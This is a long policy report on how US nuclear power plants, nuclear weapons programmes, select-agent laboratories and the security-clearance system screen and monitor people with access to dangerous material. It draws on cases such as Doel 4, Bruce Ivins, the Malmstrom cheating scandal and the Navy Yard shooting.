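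The employer learns far more about the electrician than an airline learns about a pilot who calls a peer support programme. The psychologist's results and recommendation go to the reviewing official. When the psychologist reassesses key staff, the official must learn within 24 hours about anything that could affect their fitness or trustworthiness, including a medical condition. So a reactor operator who tells the psychologist about suicidal thoughts is in effect telling the employer.

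Under the rule, a plant may not make applicants declare an earlier temporary withdrawal of access that arose from an arrest or a periodic check, provided it has ended and did not lead to a refusal. But this protection doesn't explicitly include withdrawals that began with a colleague's report, over which the worker has even less control.

### Drug and alcohol tests

Part 26 of the NRC's regulations covers fitness for duty. It deals with impairment from any cause, including illness and exhaustion, but much of its detail concerns drugs and alcohol. Plants test people for both before granting access, at random, when there is cause for suspicion, after certain events, and as follow-up to an earlier violation.

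Each year a plant must carry out at least one random test for every two people in the programme. Some workers are tested twice in a year and many are not tested at all. If the plant draws names often and independently, a worker has about a 39% chance of at least one test in a year and a 78% chance over three years. A worker with detectable traces of a drug in his body one day in three has only about a 15% chance per year of being randomly tested on one of those days.

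Laboratories can also miss the drug. Plants check them by sending disguised samples with known contents. These samples reveal unsatisfactory performance by at least one laboratory every year, according to the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal to revise the access and fitness rules. Some laboratories have reported positive samples as negative, for instance because staff did not follow procedures or neglected the equipment.

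The NRC says that 25 to 30% of drug-testing violations each year are attempts to subvert the test, mostly by workers handing in urine that is not their own. They can do this because they usually give the sample in private. The true share must be higher, since nobody can count the attempts that succeed. Under Part 26, the penalty for an attempt is permanent exclusion, while a first positive test can mean as little as 14 days without access. The fact that some workers still try suggests that they expect either to get away with it or to lose their job over a positive result.

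Contractors' staff test positive at two to three times the rate of the plants' own employees, in both pre-access and random tests. The NRC proposes to cut the annual random testing rate from 50% to 25% for most plant employees but keep it at 50% for contractors, reactor operators, security staff and some others. For employees moved to the lower rate, the chance of being randomly tested at least once in a given year would fall from 39% to 22%.

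The NRC's argument rests on some 35 years of data in which employees seldom tested positive or tried to cheat. That record is a fair reason to concentrate testing on contractors. But employees may have stayed clean partly because they expected to be tested, and data collected under the existing rates can't show how they would behave under a lower one. The NRC could find out by cutting the testing rate for employees at some plants a few years before others.

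The proposal would also let plants use saliva in all their drug tests. Staff can watch a worker give saliva, so it is much harder for the worker to substitute another sample.

A smaller proposed change would penalise more workers who admit taking someone else's prescription medicine. The plant's reviewing doctor now reports such a worker's positive drug test as a violation only if there are clinical signs of drug abuse. Under the proposal, the admission would be enough. The NRC points out that taking another person's medicine is illegal and that other federal testing programmes already work this way.

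### What colleagues have to report

Everyone with unescorted access has to train in behavioural observation and pass an exam before starting. They then take a refresher course or another exam about once a year. They must report any behaviour by others in the programme that could harm the plant's safety or security, including signs of planned sabotage.

A worker who notices an electrician slurring his words must tell her supervisor, another manager named in the plant's procedures, or the reviewing official. Part 26 requires the plant to immediately take anyone who appears impaired off safety-related duties. A breath test can then show within minutes whether the electrician has been drinking.

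Suppose instead that he has stopped talking to the crew, complains constantly about management and has twice turned up in a part of the plant where he has no work. His workmate should report this too. If she tells a supervisor, the supervisor must promptly pass the report to the reviewing official, who must reassess the man's access and decides what the reassessment involves. If the official has reason to believe that the man's trustworthiness or reliability is questionable, the plant must withdraw his access during the investigation. A breath test can't show whether he is planning sabotage or, for example, going through a divorce and looking for somewhere private to make phone calls.

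It is much easier for a worker to report a colleague when the sign is clear and a test can prove her right. When she may have misunderstood what she saw, reporting him puts his job at risk over a possible mistake. The rule doesn't require the plant to keep paying him while he is locked out, so she may well wait until she is more certain.

In 2014 Oak Ridge National Laboratory studied such programmes for the commission and made 18 recommendations. Several of those in the NRC's *Best Practices for Behavioral Observation Programs at Operating Power Reactors* deal with reasons why a colleague might keep quiet:

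- Plants should define the observable behaviours that go with each threat, so that staff know what they are looking for.
- Everyone should understand that reporting is their own responsibility and not only the supervisor's.
- Plants should protect those who report from repercussions and take care of the personal information they collect.
- Nobody should judge a worker's fitness from one glimpse at the morning safety briefing. Plants should rely on several observations over time.

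These recommendations address several of the reasons for holding back that staff gave in the energy-industry survey cited by Schouten.

Oak Ridge based its advice on published research and a comparison of existing programmes, including one in which US airport officers watched passengers for suspicious behaviour. A year earlier, Congress's auditors had found too little evidence that the airport method worked and recommended limiting its funding. Plant workers have a big advantage over airport officers because they can compare a colleague's behaviour with how that colleague has behaved for years. But the study didn't test whether plants that follow its advice receive more reports, or more accurate ones.

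### Limits on what an approved worker can reach

An insider who has passed every check may know which equipment matters and when few people are around. According to the NRC's 2022 guide, such a person could, for example, photograph security systems, tamper with safety equipment or delay emergency response staff. Plants must therefore have an insider mitigation programme, which combines the access checks and fitness-for-duty rules with cybersecurity and physical protection.

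The electrician's site pass doesn't open every door. The plant keeps a list of who may enter each vital area unescorted, limited to those whose work still requires it. A manager who directs that work must reapprove the list at least every 31 days. When the electrician finishes a job in a vital area, he should lose access to it within about a month, even if nobody doubts him.

These limits work without anyone identifying the dangerous person. They are less useful against people, such as reactor operators, whose normal work puts them next to the most important equipment. For this reason, nuclear weapons programmes also require two people to be present for some tasks.

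### The sabotage at Doel 4

On 5 August 2014 somebody opened a valve at Doel 4, a reactor near Antwerp in Belgium, and drained about 65,000 litres of lubricating oil from its steam turbine. The valve was designed to empty the oil quickly in a fire. The turbine overheated and suffered severe damage, and the reactor shut down automatically. No radiation escaped, but the plant didn't restart until December, and estimates of the cost exceeded €100 million. Belgian investigators treated it as sabotage and spent years on the case without bringing anyone to trial.

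The valve was inside a guarded site, so the saboteur was probably someone the plant had cleared to enter. The investigation also drew attention to a contractor's technician who had passed a security check and worked at Doel until 2012, then left to fight in Syria. He left long before the sabotage, and the authorities did not accuse him of it. But his case shows that a check at the start of a job is a poor way to predict what someone will believe three years later.

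After the sabotage, the plant's operator, Electrabel, added cameras and stopped people from entering some areas alone. Those measures make sabotage harder for anyone, which was useful because nobody knew who had opened the valve.

Doel 4 points to a gap in the protection that vital areas provide, although it doesn't test the NRC's rule, because Belgium's checks differ from the American ones. Vital areas contain equipment whose loss could expose the public to radiation. They usually don't include the turbine hall, where an angry employee who wants to hurt the company but not its neighbours can do enormous damage.

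### When warnings reach managers who do nothing

A few months before the sabotage, Matthew Bunn of Harvard and Scott Sagan of Stanford had published *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), a collection of mistakes that organisations made in past cases. They argue that managers tend to believe serious insider threats exist only in other organisations, and to expect too much of background checks.

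Bunn and Sagan's criticism of how organisations handle warning signs matters most for behavioural observation. Before the US Army psychiatrist Nidal Hasan shot 13 people dead at Fort Hood in 2009, colleagues and superiors had seen many signs of his growing extremism, but the army still promoted him. Bunn and Sagan attribute such failures largely to ordinary organisational incentives, which can make it easier to pass a troubling employee along than to confront him.

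A legal duty to report, with training for everyone, deals with part of this problem. The reviewing official still has to act on the reports, and works for a company that needs its operators on shift. The NRC's rule helps by making it compulsory to withdraw access once the official has reason for doubt, but it still depends on the official being willing to doubt a valued colleague.

Bunn and Sagan also advise employers to take discontent seriously, because grievances can turn a loyal employee into a saboteur. The access rule requires plants to watch for worrying behaviour but not to address its causes. A decent complaints procedure would cost little and, unlike a psychological test, would help the many angry employees who would never sabotage anything.

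### Whether the programme has stopped anyone

There is no good public evidence that the American programme has stopped a saboteur. It does catch drug users, and the NRC can measure this because it requires plants to report the number of tests each year, the results for employees and for contractors, and the number and type of attempts to cheat. PNNL, a government laboratory, used data of this kind for 2016 to 2019 to develop measures for comparing programmes, such as the rate of violations found in random tests. The NRC's reporting rule doesn't require figures on how often colleagues report behaviour unrelated to drugs or alcohol, or on what happens after those reports.

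Evidence about sabotage is much harder to obtain. As with other screening, neither the number of refusals nor a long run without sabotage shows that the checks worked, and there is no record of would-be saboteurs whom the checks deterred from applying. Existing plants all follow the same basic rule, so there is no obvious comparison group. The industry's detailed guidance on access is also secret, because it might help someone get round the checks.

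In 2012 the operator of the San Onofre plant in California reported possible tampering after finding coolant in the oil of a backup generator. One suspicious incident doesn't show whether the programme stops most saboteurs or none.

Plants could at least measure whether colleagues' concerns are reported and acted on. They could count the reports from colleagues, how many led to access being withdrawn, and how many of those concerns proved justified. NRC inspectors at plants under construction or about to restart already look at how often staff refer someone for reasons other than suspected drinking. Plants could also run exercises in which a volunteer asks odd questions about alarms or lingers where he has no work, and record who reports him, how quickly, and what the reviewing official does. These exercises would not show that the programme stops saboteurs, but they would test the reporting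 and handling of warnings, which failed before the Fort Hood shooting.

### Lighter checks for new reactors and old ones

In March 2026 the NRC created a new way of licensing reactors, Part 53, which suits a wider range of designs than the older rules for large water-cooled plants. Plants licensed under it can use lighter access checks if they meet a separate security criterion. The NRC's *Access Authorization Program for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) describes the lighter rule as proportionate to the risk and the consequences for the public. The text, in the eCFR's *Access authorization program for commercial nuclear plants*, differs from the rule for existing plants in several ways:

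| | Existing plants | Eligible new plants |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological assessment | Before access, then every 5 years for key staff | Not required |
| Training in observation | Exam before access, yearly refresher | Brief guidance can be enough |
| How observation happens | By trained colleagues at work | In person or by video |
| Criminal record update | Every 5 years, or 3 for key staff | Every 10 years |
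| Yearly review | By the supervisor | By the reviewing official |

Someone watching by video can see a worker stagger but can't smell alcohol. The NRC makes the same point in its June proposal for existing plants, which would let a clinician use video to assess a worker suspected of drinking only if a trained person is in the room with the worker. The lighter rule therefore depends on the claim that human error or sabotage at the plants it covers could do less harm. Missing an occasional drunk worker is a smaller problem if the engineers are right about that, but if they are wrong, the plant will have both a more dangerous reactor than expected and weaker checks on the people who run it.

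The NRC proposed relaxing the rules further for very small reactors on 1 May 2026. According to the law firm Pillsbury, these plants could observe staff by live video and audio, test hair for drugs, and install entrance scanners that detect drugs or alcohol. A positive scan or hair test would generally lead to another test and would not be enough for a penalty. Some operators could design their own fitness-for-duty programme, for instance if they showed that no credible operator or maintenance error could cause a dose above 1 rem, about what an American receives from natural sources in three years.

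The June proposal would also loosen the rules for existing plants. Plants would no longer have to repeat credit checks, and supervisors who see a worker regularly would no longer have to do the annual review. Fitness-for-duty refresher training, which covers how to spot impairment, would be every two years instead of every year. Plants would audit their own access programmes every three years instead of every two, and contractors' programmes every two years instead of every year. They could also check criminal records less often if they joined a government service that reports new arrests automatically.

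Some of the proposal is easy to defend. A service that reports arrests as they happen is better than a check every five years, and the NRC says repeated credit checks have added little. But the agency would drop the credit checks partly because it considers colleagues' observations better at revealing trouble. The same proposal would reduce refresher training and audits, so plants would rely more on observation while doing less to maintain it.

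The NRC is also cutting its own inspections. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the agency is retiring eight of its eleven security inspection procedures, including those on access authorisation and fitness for duty, and moving their most important parts into two new ones. The revisions would cut baseline inspections from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170, according to the article. The NRC says inspectors will still closely examine samples of a plant's work on access control and fitness for duty. If colleagues began to report less after these changes, however, the drop would not be visible in the yearly fitness-for-duty figures.

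## Nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens: yearly certification of reliability

A technician who assembles nuclear warheads for the US Department of Energy sees a psychologist every year because she belongs to a reliability programme, which certifies people for the most dangerous work and keeps checking that they still qualify. An electrician at an American nuclear power station, by contrast, may take a psychological test only once in his career. The United States has two reliability programmes for nuclear weapons. The Defense Department's Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) covers the armed forces and their contractors. The Human Reliability Program (HRP), which the Department of Energy created in 2004 by merging two earlier schemes, covers the laboratories, factories and convoys that handle warheads and bomb material.

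### Who needs certification

Both programmes select people by what they have access to. The Department of Defense manual that governs the PRP, *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), distinguishes "critical" from "controlled" posts. Missile crews, bomber pilots and people who control launch codes hold critical posts, which require top-secret clearance. Crane operators who move weapons and many of the people who guard them hold controlled posts, which require only secret clearance. Cooks and clerks in the same unit need no certification.

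The Energy Department's rule, *Human Reliability Program* in the eCFR, covers people with access to the largest and most dangerous quantities of plutonium and enriched uranium, people who work on, guard or transport nuclear explosives, and people who know the weak points in a convoy's protection. Managers can nominate other posts, but they must first consider whether tighter physical or administrative controls would make certification unnecessary, and adopt those controls where feasible.

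### What the checks involve

When an Air Force lieutenant joins a missile crew, his commander reads his personnel file, confirms his clearance and interviews him in person. A specially trained clinician reviews his medical records and tells the commander about anything that might affect his reliability. The criteria include emotional stability, sound judgement and a "positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty". Certification does not expire each year, but the commander must keep observing him on and off duty. Some posts in nuclear command and control also involve random polygraph tests (ClearanceJobs, *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained*, 2025).

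Only the Energy Department's programme is strictly yearly. Every 12 months, a warhead technician needs a supervisor's review, a medical assessment, a management evaluation and a security review. A psychologist interviews her each year and gives her a written test at least every three years.

| | Defense Department (PRP) | Energy Department (HRP) |
|---|---|---|
| Certification lasts | While the person stays in the post | 12 months at most |
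| Mental health check | Clinician screens the records, and examines the person if they are inadequate | Yearly medical assessment with a psychologist's interview |
| Drug tests | Yearly for certified Air Force members | Random, at least once a year |
| Alcohol tests | None specified in the manual | Random, at least once a year |
| Past use of hallucinogens | Any use of a drug that could cause flashbacks disqualifies | None in the past five years, and no later flashbacks |
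| Who decides | The unit's commander | The senior federal manager at the site |

The technician's supervisor must report any of a long list of concerns, from suicidal tendencies and recurring money trouble to "the appearance of being under unusual stress". That last description would fit most people at some point in their careers. The rule also resolves any doubt about a person's eligibility against that person. In effect, the Energy Department accepts more false alarms to miss fewer dangerous people.

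The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating*, a rule issued in May 2026, would attach conditional expiry dates to 29 parts of the department's regulations, including the part that requires yearly certification under the HRP. Each part would lapse unless the department extended it before its expiry date. The department said that if it received significant objections, it would withdraw the rule and go through the ordinary process of proposal and comment.

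### What they must disclose, and to whom

The technician must immediately tell the site's doctors or psychologist about any physical or mental condition that requires medication or treatment. She must also report behaviour by certified colleagues that suggests they may be unreliable. These duties are wider than behavioural observation at power stations because they include disclosing her own medical care.

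The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) requires people in the program to report medical or mental health treatment that might affect their reliability, including treatment off base or by telephone or video. If a doctor prescribes a psychoactive drug that could impair their judgement, the commander must be told immediately. They must also report concerns about colleagues, and failing to do so may cast doubt on their own reliability.

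The clinician decides which medical facts matter and may describe them in general terms, but must give the commander everything relevant to the lieutenant's suitability. If the lieutenant seeks treatment after a traumatic event, the clinician keeps the event private but passes on any diagnosis and treatment that may affect reliability. The commander, who also influences the lieutenant's promotions, may learn a good deal of this information, while an airline pilot's chief pilot usually no longer learns any of it.

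### Removal and appeal

A commander who doubts a lieutenant's reliability can suspend him from nuclear duties, for three months at first and a year at most. Any suspected suicidal behaviour leads to suspension until the lieutenant has had a mental health assessment. If the commander decides that the lieutenant no longer meets the reliability standard, he must be given written reasons within 15 working days. A more senior officer then reviews the decision within another 15 working days and may ask the lieutenant for an explanation, but the manual gives him no right to a hearing.

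If the senior officer approves, the decertification goes on the lieutenant's permanent record. He can still ask Air Force headquarters to reconsider if he has evidence that the problem no longer exists. His request goes up through his chain of command, where the two officers who removed him add their recommendations.

The Energy Department's procedure is fairer. A supervisor who reasonably believes the technician is unreliable must take her off sensitive work immediately, but the removal is not in itself a reason to stop her pay. If the site's manager then revokes her certification, she has 20 working days to ask the manager to reconsider or to request a hearing. An administrative judge from the department's Office of Hearings and Appeals, which is outside her site, hears the case, and an under secretary makes the final decision. Protecting her pay may encourage honesty more than the hearing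 does, because a colleague who reports her is less likely to cause her to lose income.

### How many people lose certification

The most detailed public figures are from 1975. According to Pentagon data later published by the Stanford physician Herbert Abrams, the PRP covered 119,625 people that year, and the services decertified 5,128 of them, or 4.3%. Drug abuse accounted for 1,970 of the removals, physical, mental or behavioural problems for 1,219, and alcohol for only 169. Soldiers drank heavily at the time, so the low alcohol figure probably reflects which cases commanders were prepared to act on, not how many soldiers had drinking problems. From 1975 to 1990, the services decertified about 2.5% to 5% of people in the programme each year, while the programme shrank to about 66,000 people.

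Neither department appears to publish recent totals, and the old ones are a poor guide to a smaller force with far more drug testing. The services still send the Pentagon yearly counts of decertifications by cause, but the standard form doesn't record how the commander learned of the problem. The Pentagon therefore can't tell from the form whether people are coming forward or getting caught.

Abrams also looked at what the programme missed in a 1991 study, summarised by Schouten, of a submarine base at Bangor in Washington State that held 1,700 nuclear weapons. Just over a fifth of the base's 5,000 service members were certified. Within one year, one certified member died by suicide, another committed a murder-suicide, and two more committed murder. Four such cases among about a thousand people is far more than would be expected by chance, although Abrams may have picked the base because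 of them. The cases show that certified people can be dangerous, but not how many dangerous people the programme had already removed. None of the four is known to have touched a nuclear weapon.

### The two-person rule

Because screening misses people, the United States also has a two-person rule, which requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon or to certain critical components. Each must know enough about the task to notice if the other does something incorrect or unauthorised. Under the PRP manual, two people who hold only interim certification, because their background investigations are unfinished, may not form a pair.

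The two-person rule makes it very hard for one person to steal a component, tamper with a warhead or launch a missile. It reduces the risk far more than any test of character does, because two saboteurs are unlikely to be paired together. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 certified people would commit sabotage if they could, and that commanders pair people at random. About one pair in 500 would include a saboteur, but only about one in 1.1 million would consist of two saboteurs.

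In nearly all of the dangerous pairs, then, safety depends on the honest partner paying attention. After years of uneventful shifts with a friend, that partner may be distracted by a phone. The arithmetic also holds only if saboteurs don't seek each other out. According to Schouten, some insiders in the 1990 study of insider crimes had conspired with one another, 92% of them for money.

The two-person rule also does not stop a person from selling what they know after work, or two people from making the same mistake. In August 2007, airmen at Minot in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles onto a bomber without noticing that the missiles carried nuclear warheads. The bomber flew them to Louisiana, and the Air Force took about a day and a half to find out. Several crews in turn had failed to check the missiles, each apparently trusting that another crew had done so.

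### Bruce Ivins

In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. The letters killed five people and made at least 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a leading anthrax researcher at USAMRIID, the Army's Maryland institute for dangerous infectious diseases. He died of a painkiller overdose in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no court tested the case. In 2011 a National Academies committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax in the letters came from. It also thought that the genetic link between that anthrax and a flask Ivins kept was weaker than the Justice Department had claimed.

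After Ivins's death, a court allowed the Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel to read his psychiatric records. (Schouten was a member, so his account of the case isn't independent of the panel's.) The panel described a long history of disturbance, beginning before the Army hired him in 1980. Ivins was obsessed with a college sorority and, by his own account, had broken into its houses. In 2000, the year before the letters, he told a counsellor that he had planned to poison a young woman. The panel concluded that his history would have disqualified him from a secret clearance if the people who granted it had known.

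According to the panel, the information was in medical records that officials could have obtained if they had followed up, but nobody did. Before 2001, civilian scientists who handled pathogens for the Army did not undergo anything like the yearly assessment of a warhead technician, and clearance investigations relied heavily on what applicants chose to disclose.

His colleagues also saw part of the problem. Ivins wrote to a friend from the laboratory about his depression and paranoid thoughts. In 2002 he admitted that he had tested for anthrax outside the secure area and cleaned it up without telling anyone. This was a serious breach of safety rules, but he kept his job. He lost access to the anthrax laboratory only years later, after further safety violations that Schouten thinks were probably due to his declining mental and physical health.

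The panel had the advantage of hindsight, because it reviewed Ivins's file after the FBI had named him. Plenty of scientists take antidepressants and confide in a friend. A rule excluding all of them would have removed many scientists from laboratories and taught the rest to say nothing. Ivins stood out because he had committed burglaries and talked of poison. An investigator who read the records could have judged him on that conduct, without predicting anything from a diagnosis. The screening failed even if he did not send the letters, because the Army gave a man with this history years of access to anthrax.

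The two-person rule might also have helped. Ivins often worked alone at night in the containment laboratory, and the FBI treated his unusually long night hours before each mailing as evidence against him.

### What changed for people who work with pathogens

In 2002, before anyone publicly suspected Ivins, Congress passed a law requiring everyone with access to the most dangerous pathogens and toxins (known as select agents) to pass an FBI check of criminal and other records. The check excludes, among others, people with serious convictions, unlawful drug users and anyone a court has committed to a mental institution. It would not reveal what a patient told a counsellor, and Ivins kept his access under the law.

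After his death, officials considered requiring a nuclear-style reliability programme in every laboratory that holds select agents. The government's biosecurity advisory board recommended against it in 2009. The board thought the evidence that such programmes stop insiders was too limited to justify the burden, and it worried that the requirement would drive scientists out of the field. Its concern about the evidence was reasonable, since nobody had shown that the PRP caught would-be saboteurs either.

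The compromise took effect in 2013 and applies to a shorter list, called Tier 1, that includes anthrax, plague and Ebola. Laboratories must assess whether people are suitable before giving them access to these agents and continue assessing them afterwards. They must also have procedures for staff to report their own problems and those of colleagues. Each laboratory designs its own assessment. Federal rules don't require a psychologist's interview, a review of psychiatric records or a second person in the lab, so a university could meet them with a questionnaire and a conversation with the supervisor. Ivins might well have passed such an assessment. On the other hand, a researcher with ordinary depression loses less by disclosing it than she would if she worked in a missile silo.

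### Does strict certification teach people to hide problems?

In January 2014 the Air Force announced that missile officers at its Malmstrom base in Montana had been sharing the answers to monthly proficiency tests. Investigators discovered the cheating while looking into drug use. Within weeks the Air Force had taken 92 officers off duty, about half of the base's launch crews. Some had cheated, and others had known about it and not reported it.

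All of these officers had passed the PRP's screening and had a duty to report colleagues whose behaviour cast doubt on their reliability. Dozens of people knew about the cheating, but no one made a report that stopped it. Cheating is easy to recognise, so an officer who won't report a colleague for sending round test answers is unlikely to report one for seeming low.

The Air Force's investigation found that the way commanders used the tests led to the cheating. The pass mark was 90%, but commanders treated anything below 100% as a failure, and scores affected promotion. Officers who knew enough to pass still cheated to get perfect scores.

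Defence Secretary Chuck Hagel ordered two wider reviews of the nuclear forces, one internal and one led by a retired general and a retired admiral, and published their findings that November. The reviewers described crews worn down by constant inspections, micromanagement and a demand for flawless records. They also criticised how the services ran the PRP, which had become an administrative burden, with commanders and clinicians afraid that inspectors would fault them for a missing note in a medical file.

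The scandal is strong evidence that people hide small failings when each one can damage a career. It is weaker evidence that they hide illness, because a wrong answer on a test and a depressive episode have different causes, and nobody has counted how many missile officers avoid doctors. But the officers' incentive to hide illness is similar to the one pilots describe, and a commander learns more about an officer's health than an airline learns about a pilot's.

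In response, Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James said that some airmen had failed but the nuclear mission had not, because inspections and simulator exercises showed that the crews could do their jobs. The Air Force removed nine commanders at Malmstrom and made the monthly tests pass-fail. The Defense Department also reissued the PRP manual in January 2015. The manual makes the commander "exclusively accountable" for deciding who is fit and forbids the services to add requirements, so inspectors should find fewer violations.

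The Air Force's current version tells commanders not to remove people merely to avoid risk. It also repeats that losing certification is neither a punishment nor grounds for one. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5210.42* (2012) gave that assurance in almost the same words 18 months before the cheating came out, but the crews had reason to doubt it. Dozens of airmen lost their certification after the flight from Minot, and an officer who can't go on shift while his friends do will probably feel punished regardless of the manual's wording.

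Colleagues still kept quiet about each other's drug use after the reforms. In 2018 the Associated Press reported that the Air Force had disciplined 14 airmen from the force that guarded the missiles at a Wyoming base, over a drug ring whose members used LSD off duty. The PRP's standards bar anyone who has ever taken a drug that can cause flashbacks, but the Pentagon had dropped LSD from its standard drug tests in 2006, after finding four positives in 2.1 million samples. Without the test, only the airmen or their friends could have revealed the LSD use, and both had strong reasons not to.

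The PRP already has one procedure that makes honesty less risky for service members. A certified service member who confidentially reports a sexual assault must tell the clinician about anything that might affect her work. If necessary, the clinician tells the commander to suspend her, without revealing that she is a victim. The same arrangement could cover a first visit for depression or insomnia, with the commander learning the reason only if the suspension lasts. Commanders would sometimes know less than they would like about someone with access to nuclear weapons, but clinicians can't warn them about people who never seek care.

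## Holders of US security clearances: continuous record checks

About four million people hold American security clearances, far too many to give each the yearly interview with a psychologist that a warhead technician gets. Until recently, the government investigated them before granting access and then again every ten years for a secret clearance or every five for top secret, according to MeriTalk. In between, it relied on holders to report their own troubles and on colleagues and employers to report what they saw. It has now replaced the scheduled reinvestigations with continuous vetting, automated checks of official and commercial records on people who hold a clearance. A mass shooting by a man with a valid clearance did more than any other case to bring about this change.

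### Aaron Alexis and the Washington Navy Yard

On 16 September 2013, Aaron Alexis, a computer technician for The Experts, a Navy subcontractor, used his pass to enter a building at the Washington Navy Yard with a shotgun hidden in his bag. He killed 12 people before police shot him dead. The FBI concluded that he believed someone was controlling him with low-frequency electromagnetic waves. He had held a secret clearance since 2008 and was not due for reinvestigation until 2018.

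Several organisations already knew something alarming about him:

| When | Who | What they knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Seattle police | He had shot out a car's tyres in what he called a blackout fuelled by anger | Arrested him, but he never faced charges |
| 2007 | Background investigators | He had an arrest he had not declared | Accepted his story that he had deflated the tyres, and did not mention a gun |
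| 2008–2010 | His Navy commanders | Police had arrested him twice more, once for firing a gun through his ceiling | Considered a less than honourable discharge, then let him leave honourably |
| 7 August 2013 | Police in Newport, Rhode Island | He heard voices through hotel walls and thought people were using a microwave machine on him | Sent a report to the naval base |
| August 2013 | Naval base police | They had the Newport report | Judged him no threat |
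| August 2013 | The Experts | Managers knew of the episode, and his mother had described earlier paranoia | Withdrew his access for two days, then restored it |
| Late August 2013 | Two veterans' hospitals | He could not sleep, but denied depression and thoughts of violence | Prescribed a sedating antidepressant |

No one had the full record of Aaron Alexis's conduct. The officials who granted his clearance never saw the Seattle police report, and his commanders did not tell them about his later arrests. Managers at The Experts, the contractor that employed him, decided that what they had heard was rumour and that reporting it might violate his privacy, although the rules required contractors to report such information. Navy investigators thought he would probably have lost his access if the company had reported it.

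In March 2014 Defence Secretary Chuck Hagel announced two remedies: automated checks to detect problems between investigations, and a new centre to pool the reports of the department's insider-threat teams. The checks would have helped earlier in the case, because an arrest in 2008 or 2010 should have produced an alert while Alexis was still in the Navy. He was plainly psychotic by August 2013, but the checks would probably have missed this because it had not led to an arrest, a lawsuit or a hospital stay. The best evidence was a police report on its way to one naval base.

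### How an alert becomes a decision

The government launched Trusted Workforce 2.0, its wider reform of vetting, in 2018. A 1995 presidential order still requires periodic reinvestigation. Jones, in *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, an article for a job site, explains that officials got round this requirement in 2020 by treating anyone enrolled in an adequate continuous vetting programme as compliant.

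The U.S. Coast Guard's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and Continuous Vetting* describes automated searches of criminal, terrorism and financial databases and public records, which can happen at any time while a person holds a clearance. None of these sources contains a therapist's notes. When a search produces an alert, staff at the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which does most of the government's vetting, check whether it is valid and worth pursuing. Investigators then gather the facts, and an adjudicator decides about the clearance. The agency may help the holder deal with a problem such as a debt, or may suspend or revoke the clearance.

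In one early case, on 31 July 2021, the agency received an alert that a clearance holder was wanted on an arrest warrant for attempted murder, over an incident the day before. The 960th Cyberspace Wing's *All DOD Personnel Now Receive Continuous Security Vetting* reports that staff validated the alert at once and told the police and the holder's security manager, and that the holder was soon arrested and lost access. The police were already looking for this person, but the alert meant the employer found out within a day or so, which could have taken years under the old system.

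Holders must still fill in forms, and DCSA (2026) now requires contractors' staff to submit an updated questionnaire every five years, whatever their level of clearance. They must also continue to report events such as arrests and foreign contacts as they happen, as well as colleagues whose apparent mental illness may affect their ability to protect secrets.

A new online portal is meant to let clearance holders report their own problems directly to the agency. In questions recorded by NISPPAC (2026), the government's advisory committee on contractor security, one security officer objected that this bypasses employers, who often help staff give a full account and may know things that employees leave out. He has a point, given what The Experts knew about its employee, the Navy Yard gunman. But holders may find it easier to admit to a debt or a drinking problem if their boss doesn't read the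 form.

### What a holder may contest

When the government wants to revoke a contractor employee's clearance, it gives the employee a written statement of reasons. The employee may answer it and ask for a hearing before an administrative judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals. The office reports to the Defense Department's chief lawyer, not to the agency that does the vetting. Its lawyers also review the statements of reasons. Its director told NISPPAC that they reviewed 1,024 in the year to March 2026 and rejected 90, or nearly 9%, as factually or legally wrong. Because these statements can end a career, that error rate is a good argument for having someone outside the agency review them.

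Service members and the department's civilian employees don't have the same protections, although the director said the department was working to extend them. Courts offer little help to any clearance holder, because the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that judges should generally not second-guess decisions about who is fit to hold a clearance. The hearing protects a holder only against the final decision. The government can suspend access before that decision, and an employer with no unclassified work may not keep the job open for the months that follow.

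### Numbers, backlogs and missing outcomes

By December 2024 about four million clearance holders were in the programme, according to Defense One (2025). The government has since been adding people in positions of public trust who don't handle secrets. The Performance Accountability Council runs the reform, and its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for April to June 2026 puts enrolment at 78% of everyone the government vets but only 54% of the public-trust group, all of whom were due to be enrolled by September 2025. The low-risk workforce comes last, and the deadline for enrolling everybody is September 2028. Agencies scheduled 7,716 periodic reinvestigations in the first quarter of 2025 but only 73 in the second quarter of 2026. DCSA stopped offering them at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions.

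Alerts requiring review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in the 2023 financial year to more than 100,000 in the spring of 2025, Czyz told Congress on behalf of its auditor, the GAO (*Personnel Vetting*, 2026). They seem to have fallen by half since then, but Jones estimated this from the bars of an unlabelled chart. Jones also cites an official rate of 1.13 alerts with new information a quarter for every 100 people enrolled, which would be one person in 22 over a year if no one were flagged twice.

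Most alerts are minor. At the Department of Homeland Security 92% were low-risk and 2% high-risk, according to Jamison (2026), in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*. (The article's count of more than 500,000 alerts there in a single quarter is hard to believe, since the department had enrolled only about 337,000 people by March.)

The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* shows that the number of serious alerts awaiting a follow-up investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in the second quarter of 2026. An alert may arrive the day after an arrest, but it loses much of its advantage over the old system if it then waits in a queue. The queue also hurts people who have done nothing wrong. A contractors' representative complained in September that unresolved alerts had stopped some employees from moving to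 new posts, and the agency admitted that it had trouble reaching some of the people concerned.

The computer system is part of the problem. The Defense Department took on building a new one after hackers stole vetting files on more than 22 million people in 2015, a breach that showed the risk of a government collecting so much data in one place. The new system was due in 2019. Czyz reports that the department had spent $2.4 billion on it and its predecessors by 2024, expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031, and now hopes to finish development in 2027. Meanwhile, continuous vetting runs on the old systems, and the whole reform has slipped from 2026 to 2028. The council rates its own progress on managing risk as "Poor".

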